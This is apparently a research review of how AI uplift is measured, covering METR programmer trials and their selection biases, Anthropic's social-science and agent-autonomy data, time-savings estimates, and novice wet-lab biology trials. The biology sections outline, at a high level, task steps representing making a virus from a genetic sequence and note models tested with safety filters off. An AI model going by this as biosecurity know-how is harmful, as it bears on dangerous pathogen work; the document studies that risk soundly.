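The error can also grow as the tools improve. Suppose a better agent saves 80% on six of the ten tasks and still saves 5% on the other four. The developer now withholds six tasks, and the true average saving rises to 50%. The trial again measures 5%. Anyone comparing the two trials would conclude that the new agent made no difference, even though the true saving had almost doubled.

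Developers also dropped tasks after the coin toss. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. This is a different kind of error because it biases the comparison even for the tasks that people submitted. If developers abandon the most tedious no-AI tasks, the remaining ones will be quicker than average, and AI will appear to save less time than it does.

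METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true time saving for these developers. This conclusion depends on whether developers can predict which tasks AI will speed up. In the first trial they were badly wrong about AI's average effect, so the tasks they withheld from the study because they expected a huge saving may not have brought one.

TFD's reanalysis split the submitted tasks by how much time the developers had predicted AI would save. It estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where they had expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, which suggests that the predictions were somewhat informative. But the analyst chose the one-hour cut-off after trying several and finding that higher ones gave a bigger difference, so the 12% is probably too high.

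TFD also makes a rough correction for the missing data. It assumes that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their savings were near the top of the range seen in the trial, which included one developer with an estimated 25% speedup. This gives an overall speedup of 20%. These assumptions favour a large effect, and TFD does not present the 20% as a best guess. But the true figure could be higher, because the method cannot account for tasks unlike any in the data, such as one that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2.

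Other problems could bias the results in either direction. Some developers told METR that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The time saved overstates AI's benefit if they produced worse code with it, but understates the benefit if they used it to write tests they would otherwise have skipped. Some also attempted different kinds of tasks once they had an agent. A developer who can now build something that was previously too much trouble has gained from AI, but there is no realistic time without AI to compare against.

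### Timing work while agents run

The trial also relied on developers to report how long each task took. Some worked on something unrelated while they waited for an agent to finish, and told METR they found it hard to say how much time belonged to each task.

Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent on task A, works on task B for 50 minutes, and then spends 15 minutes checking the agent's work. Task A would have taken 60 minutes without AI. With AI, it took 75 minutes from start to finish, which is 25% longer, but only 25 minutes of the developer's active time, which is 58% less. In a trial that relies on self-reports, some developers may report the total time and others only their active time.

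Active time is the better measure here because timing task A from start to finish counts the 50 minutes on task B twice. Task B would also have taken 50 minutes on its own, so the developer finished both tasks in 75 minutes instead of 110.

But active time can hide other delays. If the developer keeps glancing at the agent while working on task B, that task might take 60 minutes instead of 50, and the extra 10 minutes would be recorded under task B. In METR's design, task B could easily be one of the no-AI tasks, since the same person does both kinds. The interruptions would then lengthen the no-AI times and make AI look more helpful than it is. Active time also leaves out how long someone waits for the result, which matters if a colleague needs the fix by noon.

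Chat did not pose this problem in the same way, because nothing happened until the user typed the next message. The problem grows as people hand more work to agents. METR judged it less serious than the missing people and tasks, but considers the times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

### Giving people access instead of taking it away

METR has considered assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. A developer in the AI group could use it for everything and would have no reason to withhold tasks from the study. But fewer people would join if they might have to give up AI entirely. The trial would also be less precise, because programmers differ greatly in speed. When the same person works under both conditions, those differences largely cancel out.

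Researchers can avoid most refusals by recruiting people who do not use agents yet and giving some of them access. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports such a trial, which began in March 2026. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to it. Over six months, they started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

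The control group in this trial was also free to use AI. Regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's surveys doubled from 20% to 40% between March and October. In the trial, 42% of the group with free access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The gaps for data cleaning (34% against 25%) and for checking whether results held up under other methods (39% against 28%) were not much larger. The 14% is therefore the effect of offering people Claude Code, when the group offered it used AI only somewhat more than the control group. The effect of using it could be much larger.

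The trial also excluded everyone who had already adopted coding agents, so, like METR's, it left out enthusiasts. Anthropic followed about 250 of these early adopters separately and found that they produced more research than people who had not adopted agents. They may have been more productive to begin with, so this comparison is weak evidence of how much the agents contributed.

An increase in projects without an increase in papers is hard to interpret. Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so the papers may still come. Or an agent may make it easier to start a project without helping much with the slower parts, such as deciding what the results mean. The number of projects, like the lines of code in METR's first trial, can also rise without more work getting done. This is a common difficulty in research on programmers. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig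 and Mailach, 2026) reviewed the literature on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used only five. It found that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple conclusion for every setting.

### Giving everyone the same task

METR returned to a simpler design for its next experiment, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant worked on the same problem with AI, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further, run as fast as possible.

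Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours. METR reports this as a 1.8-times speed-up (8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8). This is equivalent to a 45% reduction in time, the measure used in the earlier trials.

This design removes several of the problems that spoiled the late-2025 trial. Every participant has AI, so people who refuse to work without it can still take part. METR sets the task, so participants cannot withhold the tasks where AI helps most. The time limit covers only active time, so an hour spent on something else while the agent runs does not count towards it. The design also avoids the question of how well people who rely on AI can still program without it.

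However, the pilot does not measure uplift over working without AI. Suppose a person without AI would need 16 hours to speed up the script as much as participants did in eight hours with Opus 4.6. Then Opus 4.6 makes people twice as fast as they would be without AI, and Fable 5 makes them about 3.6 times as fast. If a person without AI would also need only eight hours, Opus 4.6 adds nothing and Fable 5 makes people only 1.8 times as fast. The pilot would give the same result in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers would have to give the same task to people without AI. The recruitment problem would then return, though people may accept eight hours without AI more readily than months.

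A speed-up measured this way also depends on how quickly progress slows down. Suppose participants with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time to 21 minutes after 4.4 hours and to 20 minutes after eight. If participants with Fable 5 reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, the speed-up is 1.8, although their script is only one minute faster at that point. If the Opus 4.6 group had instead gone from 40 minutes to 20 over the same period, the speed-up would still be 1.8, but the Fable 5 group's script would have been twice as fast after 4.4 hours. When progress has nearly stopped, a small random difference in the results can also change the speed-up a lot. The size of the improvement at each hour is therefore as informative as the time needed to catch up.

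The choice of task limits the result further. A program can time the script, so an agent can try an idea, measure whether it helped, and try another without asking anyone. On the open-source projects in METR's first trial, much of what made a contribution acceptable was harder to check automatically. Assigned tasks can also favour AI in other ways. Becker and colleagues point to an earlier trial in which AI made programmers 56% faster at writing a basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of the text models learn from. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) objects that studies with assigned tasks cannot show whether developers get more done in their actual work. METR's first two trials let developers choose their own tasks for that reason, but this choice later became the source of the worst bias. METR calls the new study a pilot and published the result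 as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts.

The 1.8 figure also does not measure how much the people contributed. Testing each model without a person, the AI-alone condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, would show whether the speed-up depends on how people direct the models or mostly reflects the difference between the models.

The answer may change quickly as models improve. In Project Fetch, Anthropic randomly assigned teams of its employees to work on robot tasks with or without Claude. Later Claude models could do most of the tasks largely on their own, although they still struggled to make the robot move a beach ball precisely. Anthropic describes a sequence in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work themselves. A trial that compares people with and without AI measures the first stage well,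 but by the last stage it may mostly measure whether people let the model work without interfering.

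## Laboratory trials with novices in biology

A chat model can help with laboratory biology only by advising the person who does the work. How much this advice helps an untrained person matters for security, because the techniques used to study viruses could also be used to make a dangerous one. OpenAI and RAND each published an early study of this risk in 2024. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that these studies, like most later ones, tested text-based planning and information searches. In their own trial, novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks.

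Models from the first half of 2025 more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions, but models from the same period made no detectable difference to whether novices completed laboratory work. A later analysis of the laboratory participants' notebooks suggests that many of the failures began before they started the hands-on work.

### The Active Site trial

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates. Half came from biology-related fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of practice in the main laboratory techniques. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 people to work with the internet and AI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. It scheduled 39 four-hour sessions.

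Participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to measure tiny volumes of liquid (pipetting), keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth (cell culture), join pieces of DNA into larger molecules (molecular cloning), use cells to produce a harmless virus, and measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core tasks. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three.

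Participants received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The control group could read online forums but could not post on them or message anyone for help. The scientists who graded the samples did not know which group each one came from.

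The design left out some of the difficulty of a real project. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and a participant who failed at cloning could still attempt virus production with DNA provided by the researchers. Even a participant who succeeded at all three core tasks had not shown that they could set up a laboratory or complete the whole process alone.

### What the models could see and do

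Participants used the models through chat, in a browser on the study's laptops and phones, and only during sessions. They could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and could put the same question to several. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so an ordinary user would probably have had more requests refused.

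A model received only what the participant typed or uploaded, such as a photograph of some cells. It could not see the bench, operate an instrument or detect a skipped step. If the cells were dying and the participant did not recognise and report the signs, the model had no basis for raising the problem. The models in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues similarly lacked information when participants did not mention symptoms described in their written scenarios.

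Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. About 40% never uploaded an image. That figure may be slightly too high because it covers only OpenAI's and Google's products (Claude's logs did not include files).

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text. Over the weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped.

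People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. This is weak evidence about whether better use would have helped, because the estimate is imprecise and people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

### Completion rates

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The table gives the success rate for each task. A ratio above 1 favours the AI group.

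| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

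The main result depends on nine people, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such an effect would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, an increase large enough to be important for security.

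The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, and did not correct for testing several tasks. Attendance could also have depended on how well the work was going, so restricting the analysis to regular attenders weakens randomisation's protection against bias.

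The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates were clear, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome, but it still makes a very large effect unlikely. An example of a large effect is the fivefold uplift considered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Forecasters said that such a result in a future trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

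The AI group also got further on tasks it did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. The shorter account in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a lead at 16 of 17 steps. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the steps are not independent. If a few more people in one group start a task, that group will tend to stay ahead at each later step.

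### Wrong designs before the bench work

The AI group fell behind only at the last step of cloning. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the group's transcripts and notebooks to find out why. Their analysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

They concentrated on a part of the task that needs no laboratory skill. Before starting the bench work, a participant had to decide which of 17 pieces of DNA would join into the required molecules, and by which method. Anyone who can compare the sequences can solve this on a computer, so a chat model should have been especially useful here.

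By the trial's original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the correct ones, but only 12 of those 56 went on to succeed. It looked as if the other 44 had known what to do and then failed in the lab.

But the original coding counted a request as correct if it included the right pieces, even if the participant had also asked for others. Many had, and the notebooks showed that a large number of these participants then used the wrong pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded each participant by the pieces they used in their final attempt.

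| AI group (77 people) | Original coding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | not coded | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate from a seemingly workable design | 21% | 41% |

The same 12 people succeeded and the AI group still did no better than the control group, but the account of where the others failed changes. Of the 48 people who requested materials but did not succeed, 31 had an unworkable design in their final attempt and 17 failed with a workable one. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, but their coding did not show how many participants used a wrong design in the lab.

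Why people failed matters for predicting the next trial. A model with better knowledge of DNA would have helped little if most had failed because of clumsy technique. But if the plan was wrong, a better model could fix that without anyone becoming more skilful.

Participants may have caused some of the wrong designs themselves, by pasting in the wrong file, leaving out the target sequence or misreading a correct answer. The recoding also covers only the AI group, so it cannot show whether the models made wrong designs more or less common. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but that comparison relies on the original coding, which turned out to be too generous.

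### What correct advice might have achieved

Rodriguez and colleagues say that success at the hands-on step "could be as high as" 41%. That figure describes only the 29 people who had a workable design, and doesn't estimate how many would have succeeded if a model had given everyone the right design.

If the 31 people with unworkable designs had received correct ones and succeeded 41% of the time, there would have been about 13 more successes, for a total of 25 out of 77, or 32%, compared with 18% in the control group. If they had succeeded half as often, the total would have been about 24%. The data cannot show which estimate is more accurate.

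The rate is likely to be below 41%, partly because workable designs were not assigned at random. The participants who found one may have been more careful or better at checking a model's answers, and those habits also help in the lab. The coding could also inflate the figure. Someone who started with the right design, failed in the lab and then switched to a wrong design counts as a design failure, even though the lab work failed first.

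Time pressure works in the other direction, because a participant who settled on the right design in the last week had little time left to carry it out and might have succeeded with an earlier start. Chance adds uncertainty too, since 12 successes out of 29 is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 59%. A trial could measure the effect directly by giving a random half of the participants a design that an expert had checked.

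### Newer models and poorly written prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. The newer models also cope much better with low-quality prompts. For novices, the second improvement may matter as much as the first, because someone who does not understand a task is likely to leave out details the model needs. The researchers conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift.

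That prediction is reasonable, but the comparison measures only the advice, not what people do with it. In the earlier formula for success with AI, a better model raises a, the chance that its output is correct, but not necessarily k, the chance that the person keeps a correct output. In this trial, the person also has to carry out the advice by hand.

Newer models also still make mistakes on larger design tasks. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether a model can produce a complete, workable plan for a cloning experiment. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. On the part that asks for a full protocol, it passed 27% of the time, and 14 of the 50 tasks remained unsolved after ten attempts. Most plans came close but contained an error that an experienced molecular biologist would have caught in a routine check. The failures rarely came from missing basic knowledge.

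Ten attempts therefore produced at least one good plan for 36 of the 50 tasks. An expert could pick out a good one from the ten, but a novice probably could not. The tasks are also harder than choosing among 17 pieces of DNA, so these scores do not contradict the finding that 2026 models no longer make the particular errors that held back the 2025 participants.

### Missing skill or wrong advice

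The disagreement about the trial is largely about tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. If novices lack that knowledge, a text model can give them only limited help. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, take the view that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person. Hong and colleagues give a partly similar explanation for why participants preferred YouTube, but they also mention the models' errors and the participants' limited ability to spot them or to get better answers.

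Writing for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that manual techniques such as pipetting take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard, because many people could acquire the basic skills. Their examples include the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering biological systems.

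Most of those students had teachers, so they are weak evidence about someone working alone. The trial's control group, which had no AI or instruction, is a better test. It partly supports the argument, because most of these novices soon overcame their lack of basic manual skill. 78% passed the pipetting task and 55% succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

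The more complex tasks provide less evidence that wrong advice caused the failures. In the AI group, 17 of 29 people still failed at cloning with a workable design. Only 18% of the group succeeded at virus production, for which the researchers supplied the DNA, so no more than 18% could have completed all three core tasks even if everyone had succeeded at cloning. Wrong advice may also have contributed to the failures in virus production, but recoding the cloning step cannot show that.

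Both explanations are therefore partly right. Wrong designs account for a large share of the cloning failures, and the rest probably came from a mixture of poor technique, lack of time and further bad advice. The trial can no longer be taken as proof that hands-on skill is the main barrier, but nobody has yet tested whether good advice would have produced a large uplift.

### The Los Alamos pilot

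Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. They typed prompts at a terminal and were encouraged to use the "deep research" mode. The other five had only the internet.

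On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. The paper reports totals of four with AI and three without it after a second attempt, but the control group's successes, one on each attempt, add up to two.

An expert also stepped in whenever a participant was stuck, sometimes to help write a better prompt. This let the researchers observe every stage of the work, but it made the comparison between the groups less clear, because participants with AI had help using it that a novice working alone would not have, and the control group had help that the internet could not provide.

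While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could talk, listen and watch through a camera. The volunteers found the spoken and visual guidance distracting and went back to text, although the researchers had expected untrained people to prefer it. The model's instructions also included made-up details of the equipment, and often involved pressing a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, though some participants said that its long answers slowed them down.

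Hong and colleagues suggest that better interfaces for showing people what to do, such as augmented reality, could make AI more useful to novices. The Los Alamos trial suggests that a camera is of little use if the model misreads the images. But that was an informal trial of an early product, and it does not show how well current models would do.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from the pilot that studies of this kind should aim for detailed description and give up on statistical power. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for a formal hypothesis test to make sense. They would prefer to divide a procedure into segments, let each participant attempt every segment even after failing an earlier one, and record what happens at each point. The aim is to learn how AI helps and where a safeguard might block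 misuse without hindering legitimate work.

The argument goes too far in dismissing formal trials. Random assignment is meant to deal with differences between people, and the Active Site trial, though imprecise, produced an upper limit on uplift that ten participants could not have provided. But the trial also supports the other half of the argument. Its statistics could not show why people failed at cloning, and the participants' notebooks later helped explain the failures because they recorded which pieces of DNA each person had used.

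The two studies also show how hard it is to choose a task of the right difficulty. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that AI has room to raise the success rate, and they considered their own too easy. Active Site's core sequence met that standard, with a control group success rate of 6.6%. But almost nobody with AI could complete it either, so the trial lost most of its power to detect a difference.

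### What developers test before a release

A trial on this scale takes too long to run between training a model and releasing it. Companies usually have days or a few weeks at that stage, according to one of the Active Site researchers, writing for METR (2026). The trial took eight weeks of laboratory work and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Money was less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million and the author gives a figure of $2.9 million for the biology benchmark LAB-Bench.

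Most tests that fit in the time before a model's release have no human participants. In April 2026, SecureBio had one week to assess two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the filter on biological content switched off. In one mode, the model answered expert-level questions by itself and beat all the human experts' scores. In the other, it worked as an agent on longer tasks, and SecureBio calls those results strong but less conclusive. Neither mode measures uplift, because neither includes a novice who might leave out a detail or misread the answer.

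Developers' own laboratory trials have been small or short. Hong and colleagues list a 2025 Anthropic study, the Los Alamos pilot and work by the UK AI Security Institute among hands-on studies that had no more than ten participants or covered only a short period. Developers are also building benchmarks closer to bench work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. An agent that does this well could explain a confusing result to a novice who gives it the data.

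The METR author warns that a trial like Active Site's could understate the real risk, because participants may need longer to learn to use AI well and outside developers may take months to build tools around a new model. Hong and colleagues also say that their result, which comes from novices using ordinary chat products, is not an estimate of the worst case. People with a specialised biology agent or previous laboratory training might gain more or less. The METR author expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no established procedure for judging their success when they attempt something new.

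## Records of real use: transcripts, telemetry and surveys

In a trial, researchers decide in advance how participants may use AI. Records from deployed products show what people do when no researcher sets the rules: whether they approve each step or let an agent run, how long it works before someone steps in, and how many agents they run at once. Collecting these records does not require anyone to give up AI. After many programmers refused to work without AI in its late-2025 trial, METR (2026) listed observational data and questionnaires among the methods it would pursue next, along with shorter, more intensive experiments.

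### How long agents run before someone steps in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, some in Claude Code and the rest through the API that other companies use to build agents on Claude models. In Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests that the fall may be due to new users and to people returning from holiday hobby projects to ordinary work.

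Typical use was therefore much closer to synchronous pairing than to an autonomous run. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking each step. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

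Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In an autonomous run, nobody is available to choose an approach or provide that context or correction.

These Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions, so they presumably exclude unattended runs started by scripts. They are also nearly a year old. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 interactive sessions up to April 2026 puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

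The number of agents at Anthropic has grown faster than people's capacity to supervise them. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. For someone with a 40-hour week, that is 240 agent hours, which is possible only if some agents run in parallel. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced.

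### A five-hour horizon and a 42-minute turn

When Anthropic published its study of autonomy, METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. It may look as if even the users who gave the model the most autonomy let it do only a seventh of what it could.

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task would take a human, while turn length measures how long the agent worked in one turn. Suppose a repair would take a programmer five hours. An agent might finish it in 30 minutes, split into three ten-minute turns because the user answers a question and corrects a mistake. The longest turn would then be ten minutes, even though it is a five-hour task. A faster model would shorten the turns without making the task any easier.

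Anthropic accepts that the two figures are not directly comparable, but concludes that together they suggest people give models less freedom than the models can handle. Its better evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily, without a jump at each new model release. This suggests that growing trust, a better product or more ambitious projects are part of the cause. Users may also have good reason to hold back. On tasks at the 50% horizon, the agent fails half the time, so someone who would lose an afternoon to a failed run is right to check on it early.

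### The time-savings factor

Turn lengths do not show how much work people get done. To estimate that, METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, it calculated

time-savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ active human time with AI

METR measured active time by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once, even if the person was directing several agents. METR then gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a shortened version of each transcript and had it estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed without AI. The model was told to count only successful work and to leave out failed attempts, agent setup, and fixes for trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

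Suppose an engineer types messages in 24 ten-minute windows during a day, or 4 hours in total, and the model estimates that the finished work would have taken 16 hours unaided. The time-savings factor is 16 ÷ 4 = 4. If the engineer also spends 4 hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference, they have done 20 hours of unaided work in an 8-hour day. The factor for the whole day is therefore only 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5.

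The factors for the seven staff ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. METR treats each one as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the person became, mainly because people use agents for work they would otherwise skip. One staff member reviewed eight finished pieces of work and judged that 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated unaided time. If the same share applied to the engineer's 16 hours, only about 8.5 hours would be work worth doing by hand. Treating the rest as worthless would cut the factor from 4 to about 2.1, but the true gain depends on what the extra work is worth.

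The estimates of unaided time are also uncertain. METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones. They usually agreed to within a factor of two or three, and the model's were mostly higher. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. Its estimates were also for a general engineer, whereas staff often work in their own specialty and would have been faster. METR asked several staff how much Claude Code had sped up their day, and all gave a lower figure than the calculated one.

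The count of active time also has weaknesses. It leaves out time an engineer spends reading an agent's code without typing, such as a half-hour review, which makes the factor too high. It also counts one short message as ten minutes, which makes the factor too low. The factor is a soft upper bound, partly because the transcripts cover only Claude Code. If AI helped someone more with work outside Claude Code, their overall gain could exceed the measured factor, though METR thinks this is unlikely for its own staff.

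The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR's first trial with programmers had them do tasks one at a time, so it could have missed a benefit from running agents in parallel. But with seven people, it is hard to separate the effect of parallel agents from the person's skill or choice of tasks, and the additional tasks may be less valuable.

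### Estimates from finished code

Epoch AI adapted the method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It studied 41 core contributors to Codex rather than its users in general. Three models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken one engineer without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate for each change and added up the hours for each person and day. Days with at least 24 hours' worth of work rose from 2% of the total in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later.

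Epoch AI did not need to know how long the contributors were active, because nobody can work more than 24 hours in a day. But it had to infer which days they worked on each change from when they saved their code, so three days of work saved at once would look like one day's work. The starting figure of 2% is also only about two days out of 101. The share was around 1% for the rest of 2025 and reached 5% in early 2026, so the rise was later and more sudden than it appears from the two end points alone.

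For a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so the number of days above any fixed threshold is uncertain. The upward trend is more reliable, unless code that does the same thing has become longer as AI writes more of it. Epoch AI also treats its figures as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

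Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked what can be inferred from an even cruder measure. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa's simplest model of a researcher's output is

output = codeᵝ × other workᶦ⁻ᵝ, with the second exponent equal to 1 − β

where β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If AI also makes code 1.83 times as long for the same function, a rough estimate from METR's first trial, the real increase in code is 4.4 times and output rises by a factor of about 2.1. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. It assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and do not write extra code because it has become fun, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree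 with the modelling.

### Speed and value in METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, such as how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need to replace them, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

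The two answers can differ because people choose different tasks when they have AI. Suppose a researcher with AI spends 30 hours a week on core work and 10 hours on dashboards, and each would have taken 60 hours by hand. That is 120 hours of work done in 40, so the researcher is three times as fast at these tasks. But without AI, the researcher would have spent all 40 hours on core work and built no dashboards. Core output is therefore 1.5 times what it would have been, and the only other gain is the value of the dashboards.

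METR warns that either answer could be wrong. In its first trial, developers overestimated how much AI sped them up by about 40 percentage points. The median survey respondent estimated the value gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although that trial was finding a slowdown at the time. Both results could be right, since the respondents were mostly different people doing different work, but they were also recalling a period a year earlier.

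METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR suspects this is because they knew about the earlier misjudgement and corrected for it. It also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and it is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

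Companies have relied on weaker surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the survey's sample size, its framing and how granular its questions were. METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they question managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

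### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses several kinds of records to assess how much AI has sped up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team also had employee surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and internal data on training compute, staffing and AI use.

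Based on benchmark scores, Anthropic's models were estimated to have improved 1.9 times as fast on a capabilities index since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate, made without the latest scores from unreleased models, was about 1.7. METR concludes overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

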